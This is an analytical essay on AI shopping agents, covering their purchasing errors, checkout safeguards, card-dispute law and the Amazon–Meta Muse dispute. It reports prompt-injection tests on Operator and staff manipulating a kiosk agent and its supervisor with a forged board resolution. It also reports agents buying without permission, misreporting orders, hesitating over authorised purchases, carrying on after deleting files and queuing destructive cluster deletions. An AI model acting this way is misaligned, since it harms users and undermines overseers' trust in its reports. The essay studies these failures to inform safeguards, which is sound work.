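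Approval gives little protection against this kind of influence. The shopper sees a reasonable product at a reasonable price, and nothing on the screen shows her that the agent would have picked a better one if a seller had written its description differently. A refund won't help much either, since she may never find out.

Prompt injection is a more direct attack, because the page gives the agent instructions. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such attacks, chosen because they had all worked on some older version of the model. Without safeguards, 62% of them succeeded. Telling the model to be careful lowered that to 47%, and the full set of changes to the model lowered it to 23%. OpenAI's reviewers considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning, and a separate monitoring system caught it. Because of how the attacks were chosen, these rates are a poor guide to the risk in ordinary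 browsing.

Wall Street Journal staff spent three weeks with a Claude agent that ran an office kiosk, a test described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. Just by talking to the agent, they persuaded it to set every price to zero. It gave away nearly all its stock, bought the PlayStation for "marketing purposes" and lost more than $1,000. A second AI agent supervised it, but both agents accepted a fake board resolution staged by the staff.

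The kiosk was a business with hostile customers, so its losses don't indicate what a shopper should expect. Its supervisor's failure is more relevant. The same forgery could fool both the supervisor and the agent it supervised, whereas the checking model in Shimizu and colleagues' study saw only the shopper's concern and the product information. A person outside the conversation who had to approve every unusual purchase would probably have stopped the PlayStation purchase, and a low spending cap certainly would have.

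### Prices the agent can't check

Sometimes the agent reads everything on the page and still can't know what an order will cost. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort page that listed a nightly rate including a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could not tell whether a three-night stay would fit. If it booked anyway and went over budget, the mistake would look like the agent's, although it began with the resort leaving out the tax information.

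The researchers, who work for Evolutionairy AI, tried to find out how common this is. They assessed 330 online merchants using automated visitors that openly identified themselves. The visitors could determine the full price at only 18 of them. This probably overstates the problem, because the software gathered enough evidence to rank only 115 of the merchants. But even if all 18 were in that group, they would make up only 16% of it.

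A real shopping agent might do better than the test's automated visitors, which didn't act for a signed-in customer. It can open the checkout and enter the customer's address, which a shop often needs to calculate tax and delivery. Shops also turned many of the test's visitors away. In a wider check of 555 merchants' sites, the visitors could not read the home page at 105, including 43% of the 35 travel sites.

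American law only partly solves the problem. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required advertised prices for short-term lodging and live-event tickets to show the total, but that total may leave out government charges and shipping if the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay. An agent with a strict budget therefore may not be able to tell from the advertised total whether a purchase is within its limit.

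Out-of-date information causes a related error. Forrester, for example, reported that assistants were showing people sold-out items. In Chen and colleagues' test, using an expired quote or an unapproved seller was the main cause of 10 failures.

These errors are among the easiest to prevent. In OpenAI's checkout design, the total on the approval screen comes from the seller's system, so it would include the resort's tax. The payment token's maximum would block a later increase. An agent that uses ordinary websites needs to reach the final checkout page before it asks for approval, because approving a price from a search result gives the buyer much less protection.

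### Wrong products and false reports

An agent can read every price correctly and still buy the wrong thing, as with the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's Project Deal and the wrong food delivery in OpenAI's test. Requiring the user's approval would probably have prevented the wrong delivery, because the item's name was enough to reveal the mistake. A spending cap would not have prevented it, and there is no point in returning a meal.

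Vague requests make purchasing mistakes more likely. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents shopped at a store whose product details took effort to read. When the goal was vague, the agents skipped details they needed and made worse choices.

Chen and colleagues include a similar case in their research questions. A user said that the odds of a cut in American interest rates had jumped on Polymarket, a betting site, and asked why. GPT-6 Astra spent 1.2 cents and found that the jump was actually in the odds of a rate increase. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent almost twice as much and never checked that it was looking at the right market, so its answer scored zero. Both stayed well below the 6-cent limit, which caps what an agent can spend on the wrong question but doesn't help it identify the right one.

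Agents can also misread numbers. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator told him it had found an internet plan for $13 a month. The plan actually cost $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign on the page. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, it gave the right total and warned him that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. That one question corrected the mistake, but Fowler asked it only because $13 seemed implausibly low.

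False reports are different because they come after the purchase. Operator told Fowler the wrong total for his eggs. In Chen and colleagues' test, an incorrect expense report was the main cause of 10 failures, and 12 more involved data problems, including reporting a failed delivery as received. A shopper wrongly told that an order succeeded may have no present to give on the day, and one wrongly told that it failed may order it twice.

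No safeguard before payment can prevent a false report. The best remedy is a record that the agent didn't write. Fowler learned about the eggs from his card company's app, which didn't depend on Operator's report. OpenAI similarly tells Wallet users to look for the retailer's confirmation email. An agent could check for that email before reporting success, but the user would still have to trust the agent to read it correctly.

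### Matching safeguards to errors

The table shows which safeguards would probably have helped with each kind of error. Approval here means a step that the payment system enforces, because a request that the agent can fail to make would not have stopped the egg purchase.

| Error | Approval | Spending cap | Single-use token with a maximum | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying when asked only to search | Stops it | Stops it only above the cap | Stops it if issued after approval; useless if the agent uses a saved card | Doubtful if the shop did nothing wrong |
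| Buying the wrong product | Often stops it, if the name reveals the mistake | Rarely helps | Doesn't help | Often repairs it, but not for food |
| Unexpected tax or fees | Stops it if the screen shows the final total | Stops it above the cap | Stops increases after approval | May repair part of it |
| A second charge for one order | Stops it if the second charge needs approval | Helps only if the total exceeds the cap | Stops it | Should repair it |
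| An inflated price or a steered choice | Rarely stops it | Limits the loss | Doesn't help | Repairs it only if the shopper notices |
| A false report about the order | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Repairs a charge for goods that never came |

Shoppers are least protected when their agent has been steered to a slightly worse or more expensive product. The shopper has approved the product, the price is below her cap, the payment token works as intended, and she has no reason to ask for a refund. Checkout safeguards do little for her, so she depends on how well the agent compares products.

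Testing different safeguards on the same errors would give better evidence than this kind of reasoning. PayBench, a project by Conor Plunkett of the payments company Crossmint, would do that. His proposal on the funding site Manifund describes 50 simulated purchases and three models. Each model would attempt every purchase five times under each of three conditions: no spending policy, a written policy that the model is asked to follow, and hard limits built into its payment tool.

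The cases come in pairs that differ in one detail, and buying is right in one and wrong in the other. An agent that refused every purchase would therefore fail half of them. This matters because not buying can also cause harm, which is easy to overlook. In one proposed case, an office stays offline because the agent hesitates over a $200 router that the user has clearly authorised. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave 11 agents a $5 card to spend however they wished, and seven refused to use it (*AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*).

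Some of Plunkett's other cases would defeat a simple cap. In one, a $1 trial turns into a $39-a-month subscription. In another, an agent splits a $130 order into two $65 orders because anything over $100 needs approval. Catching the split order would take a limit on total spending rather than on each purchase. These cases are hypothetical, and the proposal contains no results, so it doesn't show how often agents get them wrong. It also leaves purchases with real money to a later phase that the requested funding would not cover. For now, PayBench is useful as a list of things to test.

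### From known errors to an error rate

Operator's purchase of Fowler's eggs is a single incident. It shows that an agent can spend money without permission, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar requests Operator handled correctly. The kiosk is also a single case, and an extreme one, because its customers were journalists trying to make it fail.

The results from OpenAI and from Chen and colleagues are laboratory rates with a known number of attempts, so they can be used to compare models or safeguards. But the researchers decided how many traps to include. Dishonest sellers were the main challenge in about a third of Chen and colleagues' payment tasks, and most shoppers presumably meet them far less often. The 12% of attempts with a payment or budget error would change with a different mix of tasks, even if every model behaved the same.

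Neither the incidents nor the experiments are enough to determine the field rate, which is the share of real orders that turned out to be wrong.

Companies have some of the records they would need. Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that Google's payment system can trace an agent's spending but doesn't help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues similarly argue that the signed records in such systems can prove what was in the cart, but not that the cart matched what the person had asked for.

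Returns and complaints would be an incomplete record of agents' purchasing errors. One man told Fortune that if his agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably still complain to the Gap and expect a refund. The shop might then record an ordinary return, with no sign that an agent had made the mistake. Other shoppers would keep the blazer because returning it was too much trouble.

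Even a large number of errors could therefore go unnoticed. Suppose that 600,000 people, roughly the lower estimate based on Meta's figures, each bought one thing through Meta's Muse, and that 1% of the orders were wrong. There would be 6,000 bad orders, worth $1.2 million at the average price of $200. Spread across many shops, they might look like a small, ordinary rise in returns.

This weakens the claim that checkout is a mass test of AI agents. Millions of purchases can show a lot about what people are willing to try, but they show how reliable agents are only if somebody counts the mistakes. A lack of scandals could mean that agents are very reliable, that careful users catch most of the errors, or that many small losses go unreported. These possibilities have different implications for whether agents should be allowed to buy without asking.

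Walmart gives each agent its own profile within a customer's account, so it could compare returns of items that Muse bought with returns of similar items that the same customers bought themselves. People order the wrong size too, so this comparison would be more informative than Muse's return rate alone. Walmart could also ask a random sample of customers whether each order was what they had wanted, which would catch some of the mistaken purchases that people don't return.

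## How the payment system contains a mistaken purchase

An agent's mistake costs nothing if someone stops the order before payment, and usually little if the shop takes the goods back. When neither happens, someone has to bear the loss. Card companies built most of the systems that handle these cases long before AI agents existed, and are now adapting them.

Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy a medium winter coat for up to $200, including delivery. The agent finds a suitable coat at exactly that price but orders it in a large.

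### What a payment token can block

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the open standard that OpenAI and Stripe developed for Instant Checkout, the agent and the shop put the order together in a checkout session. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2026) lists the agent's basic operations as creating, retrieving, updating, completing and cancelling the session. The shop charges the card only when the agent completes the session, so cancelling before then costs the shopper nothing.

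To complete the session, the agent needs a payment token. The token for the coat would work at only one shop, for one session and up to $200, and it would expire at a set time. If the shop tried to charge $220, the payment would fail, and a thief who copied the token couldn't spend it at another shop. OpenAI lets merchants get this protection by using either Stripe's version of the token or the protocol's own specification with their existing payment processor.

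None of these limits would block the large coat, because the shop, the price and the timing are all as the shopper agreed.

A tight limit can also block orders that the shopper wants. If a grocery shop substitutes a bigger pack and the total rises by $2, the charge will fail on a token capped at the approved amount. A slightly higher cap would allow this charge, but it would also let a dishonest shop add the same $2.

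Each ChatGPT Wallet token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the dot enters in the retailer's ordinary checkout. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) describes the tokens as transaction-specific and limited-use, and Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* calls them single-use, so a second charge should fail. Neither article explains whether the card network would reject a first charge above the total the user approved.

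Visa also ties its tokens to a particular agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. This lets the network distinguish an agent's charges from the shopper's own. The network could presumably also cut off a misbehaving agent without replacing her card.

### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed records called mandates. A cryptographic signature lets others check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Khan and colleagues describe a workflow with an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate.

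The intent mandate records what the shopper wants and on what conditions, such as a medium coat for up to $200 by Friday. It matters most when she won't be there to approve the order. The cart mandate lists the exact items and the price, and if she is present, she signs it before the agent pays. If anyone then changed the coat or the price, the cart would no longer match her signature. The payment mandate goes to the card network and issuer to show that an agent took part in the purchase.

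These records can help settle a dispute over the coat. If the cart mandate specifies a medium and a large arrives, the shop made the mistake. If the intent mandate specifies a medium but the cart mandate specifies a large, the mistake happened before the shop accepted the order. If the shopper signed that cart, she missed the mistake. An intent mandate that mentions only "a winter coat" doesn't record which size she wanted. A valid signature doesn't show that the agent's reasoning was sound.

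A genuine mandate can also be out of date. The shopper might authorise a purchase on Monday, and the agent might not find the coat until Wednesday, after the shop has raised the price or made it a final sale. AP2 can establish that the shopper gave permission, but *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) argues that the merchant must still decide whether that permission fits the current price, stock and policies.

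Sfiris wrote software that records the facts behind a decision and compares them with the current facts just before the agent acts. In seven simulated cases, the software permitted an action. Sfiris then changed an important fact, such as the price, the stock or the return policy, and the software blocked the action until it had made a fresh decision. In five further tests, Sfiris bypassed one safeguard at a time, and each time the predicted unsafe action went through. Sfiris wrote both the rules and the cases, so the results show that the check works as designed, but not how often a real shop would need it.

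### Three parties that can refuse

The shopper can refuse an order on the approval screen. The Paypers reports that banks and card networks continue to evaluate Wallet transactions, so her card issuer can refuse the payment even after she has approved it. The merchant can decline the order or stop the agent from reaching the checkout.

The card issuer, the shop and the shopper each have different information. The issuer sees the shop, the amount and the card's history, so it might stop a $200 payment to a shop with many fraud complaints, but it usually can't see the size of a coat. The shop knows the size and the delivery address. If the shopper has an account there, it might also notice that she bought the same coat last week. Only the shopper knows that she wanted a medium, so the issuer and the shop could both do their jobs perfectly and still let through an order for the wrong size.

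### Amazon's block on Muse

Merchants can also block an agent altogether. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse less than two weeks after its release, as first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Meta's AI agent, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who tried to use Muse on Amazon's site saw a series of pop-ups warning that the agent violated Amazon's terms of use.

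Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, argued that outside applications should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to participate. She added that food delivery apps and online travel agencies normally require businesses to opt in. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details.

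Meta had previously said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything Muse sends online. It had also said that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions. If Meta counts purchases as sensitive, this is further evidence that Muse's users approve each order.

Some of Amazon's objections are about containing mistakes. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer will struggle to trace agents' errors or to adjust its fraud checks for agents. Jolyen (2026) points out in *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration* that Amazon could face complaints when an outside agent places a wrong order.

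But Amazon also has a large commercial interest in keeping Muse out. It earns $68.6 billion from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and an agent could bypass the ads. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Amazon's executives also worry about the quality of Muse's search results and about losing their relationship with customers. Amazon has its own agent that shops on other companies' sites. It says this agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, a weaker standard than the opt-in it wants from Meta.

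In 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and a lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). No other federal appeals court had yet considered how the federal law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The ruling didn't require Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon can still try to enforce its terms of service as a contract.

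Amazon probably lost few sales by blocking Muse. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers were buying through outside agents. Shoppers can also research products with AI and then buy from Amazon themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website.

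Other retailers have chosen differently. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion company Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but bars agents from its own checkout. Amazon may relent. By 25 November it had held several rounds of talks with Meta, mainly about advertising and search results, without reaching a deal. Jassy said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". That condition is about money, so we may learn little from Amazon's eventual decision about whether Muse makes too many mistakes.

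The block did prevent Muse from making any mistakes on Amazon, but only by preventing all its correct purchases there too.

### Getting the money back

If none of the three parties catches the large coat, the cheapest remedy is to cancel the order before the shop sends it. The shopper has to notice the mistake in time, and an alert from her card company may help. After the coat arrives, she can return it for a refund under the shop's ordinary policy.

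If the shop refuses, she can ask her card issuer for a chargeback. Under the partnership Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, Visa is responsible for fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A dispute over an agent's purchase therefore goes through much the same channels as any other card dispute.

In the United States, the federal Regulation Z gives credit card holders a right to dispute a "billing error". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* (2018) defines the term to include charges for goods that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The card technology company Marqeta gives the wrong item, the wrong quantity and late delivery as examples.

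The shopper must send written notice within 60 days of the statement that shows the charge. She doesn't have to complain to the shop first, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance. The issuer must acknowledge her notice within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the dispute, and must resolve it within two billing cycles and no more than 90 days. If she says the goods never came, the issuer can't declare the charge correct without proof that the shop sent them, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The issuer can't charge her for raising the dispute, even if she is wrong.

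These rights depend on what the shop agreed to deliver. If the order was for a medium and the shop sent a large, the shopper has a good claim. If the agent ordered a large by mistake, the shop delivered what the order specified. Her best hope is the shop's return policy, which wouldn't cover a final sale.

A shopper's protection also depends on the type of card. *Disputed Territory* (2020), by the American credit union trade association NAFCU, explains that Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, lets people recover money for undelivered goods, while Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no such provision. Wallet users can add either kind of card, according to Business Today. A shopper whose agent might buy from an unfamiliar shop would be safer with a credit card.

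### Unauthorised use of a card

American law gives much stronger protection when someone uses a card without permission. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

A cardholder gives someone actual authority when she tells him he may use the card. Implied authority follows from other things she has allowed him to do. Apparent authority exists when her conduct gives a shop or bank good reason to believe he has permission, even if he doesn't. Regulation Z leaves state and other law to determine whether any of these exists.

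A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, or the value of what the unauthorised user obtained before she reported it, if that is lower. She often owes nothing for online fraud, because under the CFPB's official commentary an issuer can't hold her liable for an unauthorised internet order made using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first investigate. It can check whether the purchase fits her usual pattern, where the goods went, and what she knows about the person who used the card. It can't reject her claim just because she won't file a police report. She keeps this protection even if she misses the 60-day deadline for billing errors.

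### When the shopper authorised the agent

The law hasn't settled whether an agent's wrong purchase counts as unauthorised when the shopper gave the agent permission to shop. The rules refer to a "person" who uses the card, and software isn't a legal person. A court could treat the agent as a tool, which would mean that the shopper used the card herself and the purchase couldn't be unauthorised. Or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who used the card.

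The second reading wouldn't necessarily help her. Under the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder who gives her card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, is liable for his purchases even if he exceeds the authority she gave him, until she notifies the issuer that he may no longer use the card. If the same reasoning applies to agents, a shopper would have to pay for the first mistake but could protect herself against later ones by withdrawing permission.

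Debit card rules also hold consumers responsible for some purchases they didn't ask for. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes purchases by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting them. *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims*, by the payment network SHAZAM, gives the example of a friend who borrows a consumer's card to buy one missing ingredient and adds a few things for himself. The consumer is responsible for the extra groceries. An agent that adds $12 travel insurance to a flight has done something very similar.

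A shopper would have a better argument if she had never authorised the agent to buy anything. Operator, for example, had no actual authority to order Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. But it used his Instacart login and saved card, so his issuer would have seen a grocery order from a familiar service, delivered to his home. He also received the eggs, which might count as a benefit.

Whether a card charge was authorized can depend on apparent authority. In an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered a dispute over a company's American Express card. Both sides agreed that the person who ran up the charges had neither actual nor implied authority. The court still had to decide whether she had apparent authority, because that would have made the charges "authorized".

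The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity might encourage issuers to treat an agent's purchase as the user's own. If the user is the one who "accessed" Amazon through an agent, an issuer could easily argue that she also used the card. But the court was interpreting anti-hacking laws at an early stage of a case, so the ruling doesn't settle who is liable for a card payment.

The rules might treat fraud differently. Under the CFPB's commentary, a transaction is unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud. If a thief hides an instruction in a web page and the agent obeys it, the shopper can argue that the thief initiated the purchase. Her card issuer might reply that she chose to let the agent read web pages and use her card. Her argument seems stronger, at least if the thief got the goods, but it would be harder to make if the agent had only been tricked into paying an inflated price.

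The card industry hasn't publicly resolved who pays for an agent's mistake either. Visa's Jack Forestell acknowledged to Fortune that a purchase could pass both of the company's usual tests, the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing, even though "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", which describes an agent's mistake well. He said Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such problems, but that doesn't settle who pays when prevention fails. In June, The Next Web listed that question among those still unresolved.

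The launch of ChatGPT Wallet in November didn't make clear whether a shopper can dispute a purchase because the agent chose the wrong item. The Paypers gives claims over defective items as an example of the "eligible disputes" that a card's protections still cover. A coat with a broken zip would presumably be eligible, but an undamaged coat might not be if the agent ordered the wrong size, particularly since Wallet would have a record that the shopper approved the purchase.

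Under current rules, a shopper who lets an agent buy for her should expect to pay for its honest mistakes unless the shop agrees to take the goods back.

### Who loses on a $200 order

The coat example shows how the shopper and the shop share the loss from a return. Suppose the shop paid $120 for the $200 coat and spends $8 on delivery, so it makes $72 if the shopper keeps it. If she returns it, she pays $8 in postage and gets her $200 back. The shop loses the $8 it spent on delivery, spends $7 on inspecting and repacking the coat, and has to resell it for $20 less. These costs are invented, but the $200 price is close to the average that Meta reports for purchases through Muse.

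In the fraud cases, a thief has used the shopper's card details to order the coat online for himself. The table shows each party's loss compared with no order, leaving out card fees and staff time spent on disputes.

| What happened | User loses | Merchant loses | Card issuer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake, returnable | $8 | $35 | $0 |
| Agent's mistake, final sale | Up to $200 | $0 | $0 |
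| Fraud, and the issuer recovers the money from the merchant | $0 | $128 | $0 |
| Fraud, and the issuer can't recover it | $0 | $0 | $200 |

The user's loss on a final sale is $200 minus whatever the coat is worth to her. She might wear it anyway, or sell it for $80 and lose $120. Her issuer could refund her as a favour to a good customer, but it would then have to absorb the cost or try to recover it from a shop that had done nothing wrong.

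In a fraud case, Regulation Z determines what the cardholder owes her issuer, and the card networks' rules determine whether the issuer can pass the loss to the merchant. For online orders, the issuer can usually recover the money from the merchant unless an extra security step verified the cardholder, although America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* attributes issuers' losses to the legal limits. Wallet's face or fingerprint check might count as that extra step, which would leave more of the loss with issuers, but the launch coverage doesn't address this.

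If a fake shop takes the $200 and sends nothing, the payment may not count as unauthorised, because the shopper or her authorised agent made it. On a credit card, she can still claim a billing error because the coat never came. If the fake shop has disappeared, the payment companies will probably have to absorb the loss. On a debit card, she would depend on her bank's policy or the card network's rules.

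The table has no column for the agent's maker because these card rules don't assign it any of the loss. The maker could still promise to reimburse users for mistakes, or a user could try to sue it. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now, so it has no direct revenue from them to fund refunds. Meta could use some of its planned fee on Muse's sales to cover wrong orders. A company that had to pay for its agent's mistakes would have a much stronger reason to prevent and count them.

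### Genuine orders that look like fraud

Merchants can reduce their fraud losses by refusing suspicious orders, but they will also refuse some genuine ones. Many merchants have tuned their fraud systems to stop automated checkouts, which include purchases made by agents. Help Net Security points out that these merchants now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones.

A simple calculation shows when a shop should refuse. Let P be the price, m the profit on a genuine order, and f the chance that the order is fraudulent. If the shop bears the whole fraud loss, it loses P − m on a fraudulent order, which for the coat is $128. Its expected profit from accepting is

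(1 − f) × m − f × (P − m) = m − f × P.

The shop should therefore accept the order only if f is less than m ÷ P, its profit as a share of the price. For the coat, that is 36%. An electronics shop that makes $10 on a $200 item should refuse any order with more than a 5% chance of fraud.

Now suppose that the fraud system detects signs of automation and estimates a 10% risk of fraud. The clothes shop should accept the order, but the electronics shop should refuse it, even though nine out of ten such orders are genuine. Shops with thin profit margins are therefore likely to turn away the largest number of honest customers who use agents. Those customers may miss a sale or, if they don't notice the refusal, wait for a parcel that isn't coming.

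The remedy is better information about each order. OpenAI asks retailers to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to sign their requests so that websites can verify which bot sent them. It is also working with fraud-prevention companies, including Forter and Riskified, to help their systems recognise agents' purchases. Even the electronics shop should accept Wallet orders if it can distinguish them from anonymous bots' orders and finds that only 1% of Wallet orders are fraudulent. The coverage of Wallet's launch doesn't indicate how often genuine purchases fail in the meantime.

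### The cost of returns

Returns cost the merchant money even when everyone is honest. In the coat example, a returned order costs $43 in total, and the shop bears $35 of that even though the agent made the mistake. If the shop also offers free return postage, it bears all $43.

Whether a shop should still accept orders from agents depends on whether the agents bring in new customers. Suppose people return 10% of the coats they order themselves and 15% of those their agents order. The shop then makes an average of $61.30 on a customer's own order and $55.95 on an agent's. If the customers would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the shop gains $55.95 per order. If they would have bought from the shop anyway, it makes $5.35 less per order than it would have without the agent.

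Amazon, which already attracts many shoppers, is probably closer to the second position, and it could also lose advertising revenue. A small shop with few regular customers has more to gain from agents and can tolerate more of their mistakes.

A shop that finds agents' orders too costly could also charge for returns or sell to agents only on final-sale terms. A final-sale rule would save the shop $35 on each wrong coat, but it could raise the shopper's loss from $8 to as much as $200.

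## Which lessons carry over to other actions by agents

When an agent buys the wrong coat, protections limit the shopper's loss. Few of these protections apply when an agent sends emails or changes software, so a good record at checkout could be a poor guide to the harm an agent might do in other tasks.

### Checkout beside five other actions

The table compares a purchase with five other things people might let an agent do. "Production software" means software that customers or staff already rely on.

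| Action | Stated maximum loss | Single moment of commitment | Reversible | Outside party able to refuse | Harm to third parties | Same error across many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from a shop | Yes, the total or a cap | Yes, payment | Often | Shop and card issuer | Usually small | Possible, in many small losses |
| Sending a message | No | Yes, sending | Rarely, once someone reads it | A spam filter at most | Often | Possible, and hard to spot |
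| Deleting files | No | Sometimes, though one command can delete thousands | Only with a backup | Usually nobody | If others share the files | Possible, with no one counting |
| Transferring money by bank | Yes, the amount | Yes, sending | Rarely without the recipient's help | Both banks | Small, unless the money is someone else's | Possible, and attractive to thieves |
| Changing production software | No | Sometimes, the release | The code usually, lost data often not | A colleague, if the company requires review | Yes, every customer | One change can reach them all |
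| Running unattended for days | Only if every tool has a limit | No | Partly, but later work builds on early mistakes | Depends on the action | Depends on the tools | Many copies can repeat it before anyone looks |

Even the first row is a generalisation, because the price of a purchase doesn't limit other kinds of harm, such as a supplement reacting with the shopper's medicine.

A bank transfer looks like the closest match to checkout, because it has a stated amount, a clear moment of commitment and two banks that can stop it, but the money is much harder to get back. A shop accepts a return partly to keep a customer, whereas a stranger who receives $2,000 by mistake may spend it. The sender also can't ask for a chargeback, because she didn't use a card.

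Sending a message also has a clear moment of commitment, but no price. A wrong email could do no harm or lose a client, and it may embarrass someone who never used the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, and gives an email to a customer as an example. The share would probably be higher in office work, because almost half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. Anthropic's Claude model classified the actions, and the company couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

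File deletion has a worse record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the command line uses that symbol for the home folder. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People seldom post about agents that handle files correctly, so these percentages describe reported failures and don't measure how often agents fail.

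Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them. This gives deletion, like a purchase, a moment of commitment and a way to undo it. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer for the user to reject, though a tired user might accept them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Undoing file changes does not reverse the leak of a password.

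Changes to production software can harm many people besides the one who authorised them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long internal session in which an agent tried to stop programs across roughly two thousand "pods", the units a computing cluster uses to run software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Engineers can often restore an old version of a program within minutes, but by then customers may have lost data or acted on wrong information.

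An agent that runs unattended for days could do all of these things, and no single question to its user would cover them. There is little published evidence on runs this long. In early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Runs have since become longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and the self-driving company Nuro leaves research agents working overnight.

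The last column of the table applies to every row because so many people use the same few models. Suppose an update made a model order the wrong size for 100,000 shoppers. At $43 per returned coat, as in the earlier example, the errors would cost $4.3 million, spread over many shoppers and shops, and some large retailer would probably notice the returns. No retailer would see the errors if the update instead made the model delete the wrong folder for 100,000 people.

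### What uneventful purchases can prove

Suppose that agents complete n purchases and none ends in a severe failure. If every purchase has the same chance p of failing severely, and the failures are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

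p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. The true rate may be far lower, but the lack of failures doesn't prove it.

| Purchases with no severe failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected loss per action if a failure costs $200 | Expected loss per action if a failure costs $10 million |
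|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 6 cents | $3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.02 cents | $10 |

No company has published a clean record of either size. Three million is slightly more than the highest rough estimate of how many people have bought something through Meta's Muse.

At a rate of one in a million, another 3 million actions would produce about three severe failures. At $200 each they would cost $600, which a retailer could refund without difficulty, but at $10 million each they would cost $30 million, or an average of $10 per action. That could easily exceed the benefit if the agent saves somebody only a few minutes of work. The average is also misleading for a company that a single $10 million loss would bankrupt. At $10 million per failure, the clean record would have to cover 150 billion actions to bring the upper bound on the expected loss per action down to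 the same 0.02 cents.

Long runs also give an agent many chances to fail. After 10,000 purchases without a severe failure, the severe failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. An unattended agent that took 5,000 actions at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one severe failure. After 3 million purchases without a severe failure, the same calculation gives 0.5%.

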